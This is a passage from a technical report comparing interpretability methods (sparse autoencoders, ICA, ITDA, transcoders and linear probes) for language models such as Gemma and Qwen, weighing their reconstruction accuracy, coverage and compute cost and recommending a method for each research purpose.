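The claim about reconstruction is better supported. SAEs clearly beat PCA at the same number of coefficients, and ITDA did much worse than SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. But public SAEs still leave sizable errors. Delisle and Tan found that one SAE for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B left 23% of the variance unexplained with about 38 active latents, and another left 19% with about 76.

Anyone who puts the reconstruction back into the model needs it to be accurate, especially in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues found that errors there raise the model's prediction loss more than errors in attention or MLP outputs do. Someone who only wants to read a few latents has less reason to care how well the rest of the activation is reconstructed.

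### How quickly dictionaries go out of date

An SAE is trained on one layer of one model, so every new model needs new SAEs. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs came out about nine months after Gemma 3. In the meantime, anyone studying Gemma 3 had to train their own SAEs or use another method.

A dictionary trained on an old model cannot be used to explain a new model's behavior, but it remains useful for testing methods. Much of the 2026 research on decomposition methods still uses Gemma-2-2B, partly because so many SAEs exist for it.

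Teams can also finetune an existing dictionary, which takes less compute than training a new one. McDougall and colleagues made SAEs for Gemma 3's chat versions by finetuning the base models' SAEs on conversations. They expected this to work because most latents had carried over in earlier experiments. Finetuning helps with different versions of the same model, but a new model family still needs its own SAEs.

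Published SAEs cover more layers than they did in 2024, which weakens the objection that most layers have none. The first Gemma Scope covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only three of the 46 layers in the 27-billion-parameter one. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer at all five model sizes, but offers its full range of dictionary sizes for only four layers per model.

*Qwen-Scope* includes a chat version of only one of its seven models and has no SAEs for attention or MLP outputs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 to fill both gaps. Neither Google's releases nor *Qwen-Scope* covers a model with more than 35 billion parameters, so the simpler methods have the least competition from released SAEs on the largest open models.

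If researchers judge SAEs only by task performance, the case for training one is weak, because supervised methods mostly beat SAEs at detecting and steering known concepts. Whether training is worthwhile therefore depends on what a researcher wants to do.

### Choosing a method by purpose

| Purpose | Start with | Consider training a dictionary if |
|---|---|---|
| First look at a layer | a public SAE, or PCA and ICA if there is none | the first look finds something that needs finer detail |
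| Circuit tracing | MLP activations, and public SAEs or transcoders where they exist | people can't make sense of the neurons and no public dictionary covers the model |
| Monitoring a known concept | a linear probe | never for this purpose alone |
| Searching for unknown concepts | a public SAE | none exists for the model, and the concepts may be rare |
| Comparing many checkpoints | ITDA | there are only a few checkpoints and the question concerns particular concepts |

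For a first look, ICA is preferable to training a new SAE, partly because it takes less compute. At the speed of the A100 in the earlier example, collecting the activations and fitting ICA would take a few minutes per layer, so a researcher could look at every layer before deciding where an SAE is worthwhile, as *ICA Lens* recommends. If a public SAE with descriptions already exists, using it takes even less work.

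Circuit tracing can require the dictionaries that take the most compute to train. Many researchers use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers are linear, which makes them easier to trace. Some features are spread over several layers. Cross-layer transcoders try to capture these by learning connections between every pair of layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. MLP activations need no fitting and gave circuits about as small as those from SAEs, so it makes sense to try them first. Leask and colleagues themselves do not recommend replacing public SAEs with ITDA for circuit tracing.

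Monitoring takes little computation with either a linear probe or a single latent of a JumpReLU SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, each takes about 4,600 operations per token. The JumpReLU latent's value depends only on its own encoder row and threshold, whereas a TopK SAE has to compute all 73,728 pre-activations to find the largest. The probe is preferable because it is usually more accurate, and labelled examples of a known concept are usually available to train it. An existing SAE may still help find faults in those examples.

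The best reason to train an SAE is to search for unknown concepts, particularly if they may be rare. A sensible compromise is to train only one SAE, at a promising layer. This takes about half a day of GPU time for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, which is feasible even for a small project. It would still be worth running ICA or clustering on the same data, since nobody has shown that these methods would miss the concepts that matter.

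ITDA saves a lot of time when there are many checkpoints. For 100 checkpoints of GPT-2 Small with 12 layers each, ITDA would take about 160 hours and SAEs between 2,400 and 9,600. ITDA dictionaries can also be compared directly, unlike separately trained SAEs. With only two or three checkpoints, it may be better to train an SAE on one and finetune it on each of the others, as McDougall and colleagues did for chat models. Finetuning keeps most latents comparable and is likely to give a more accurate reconstruction than ITDA.
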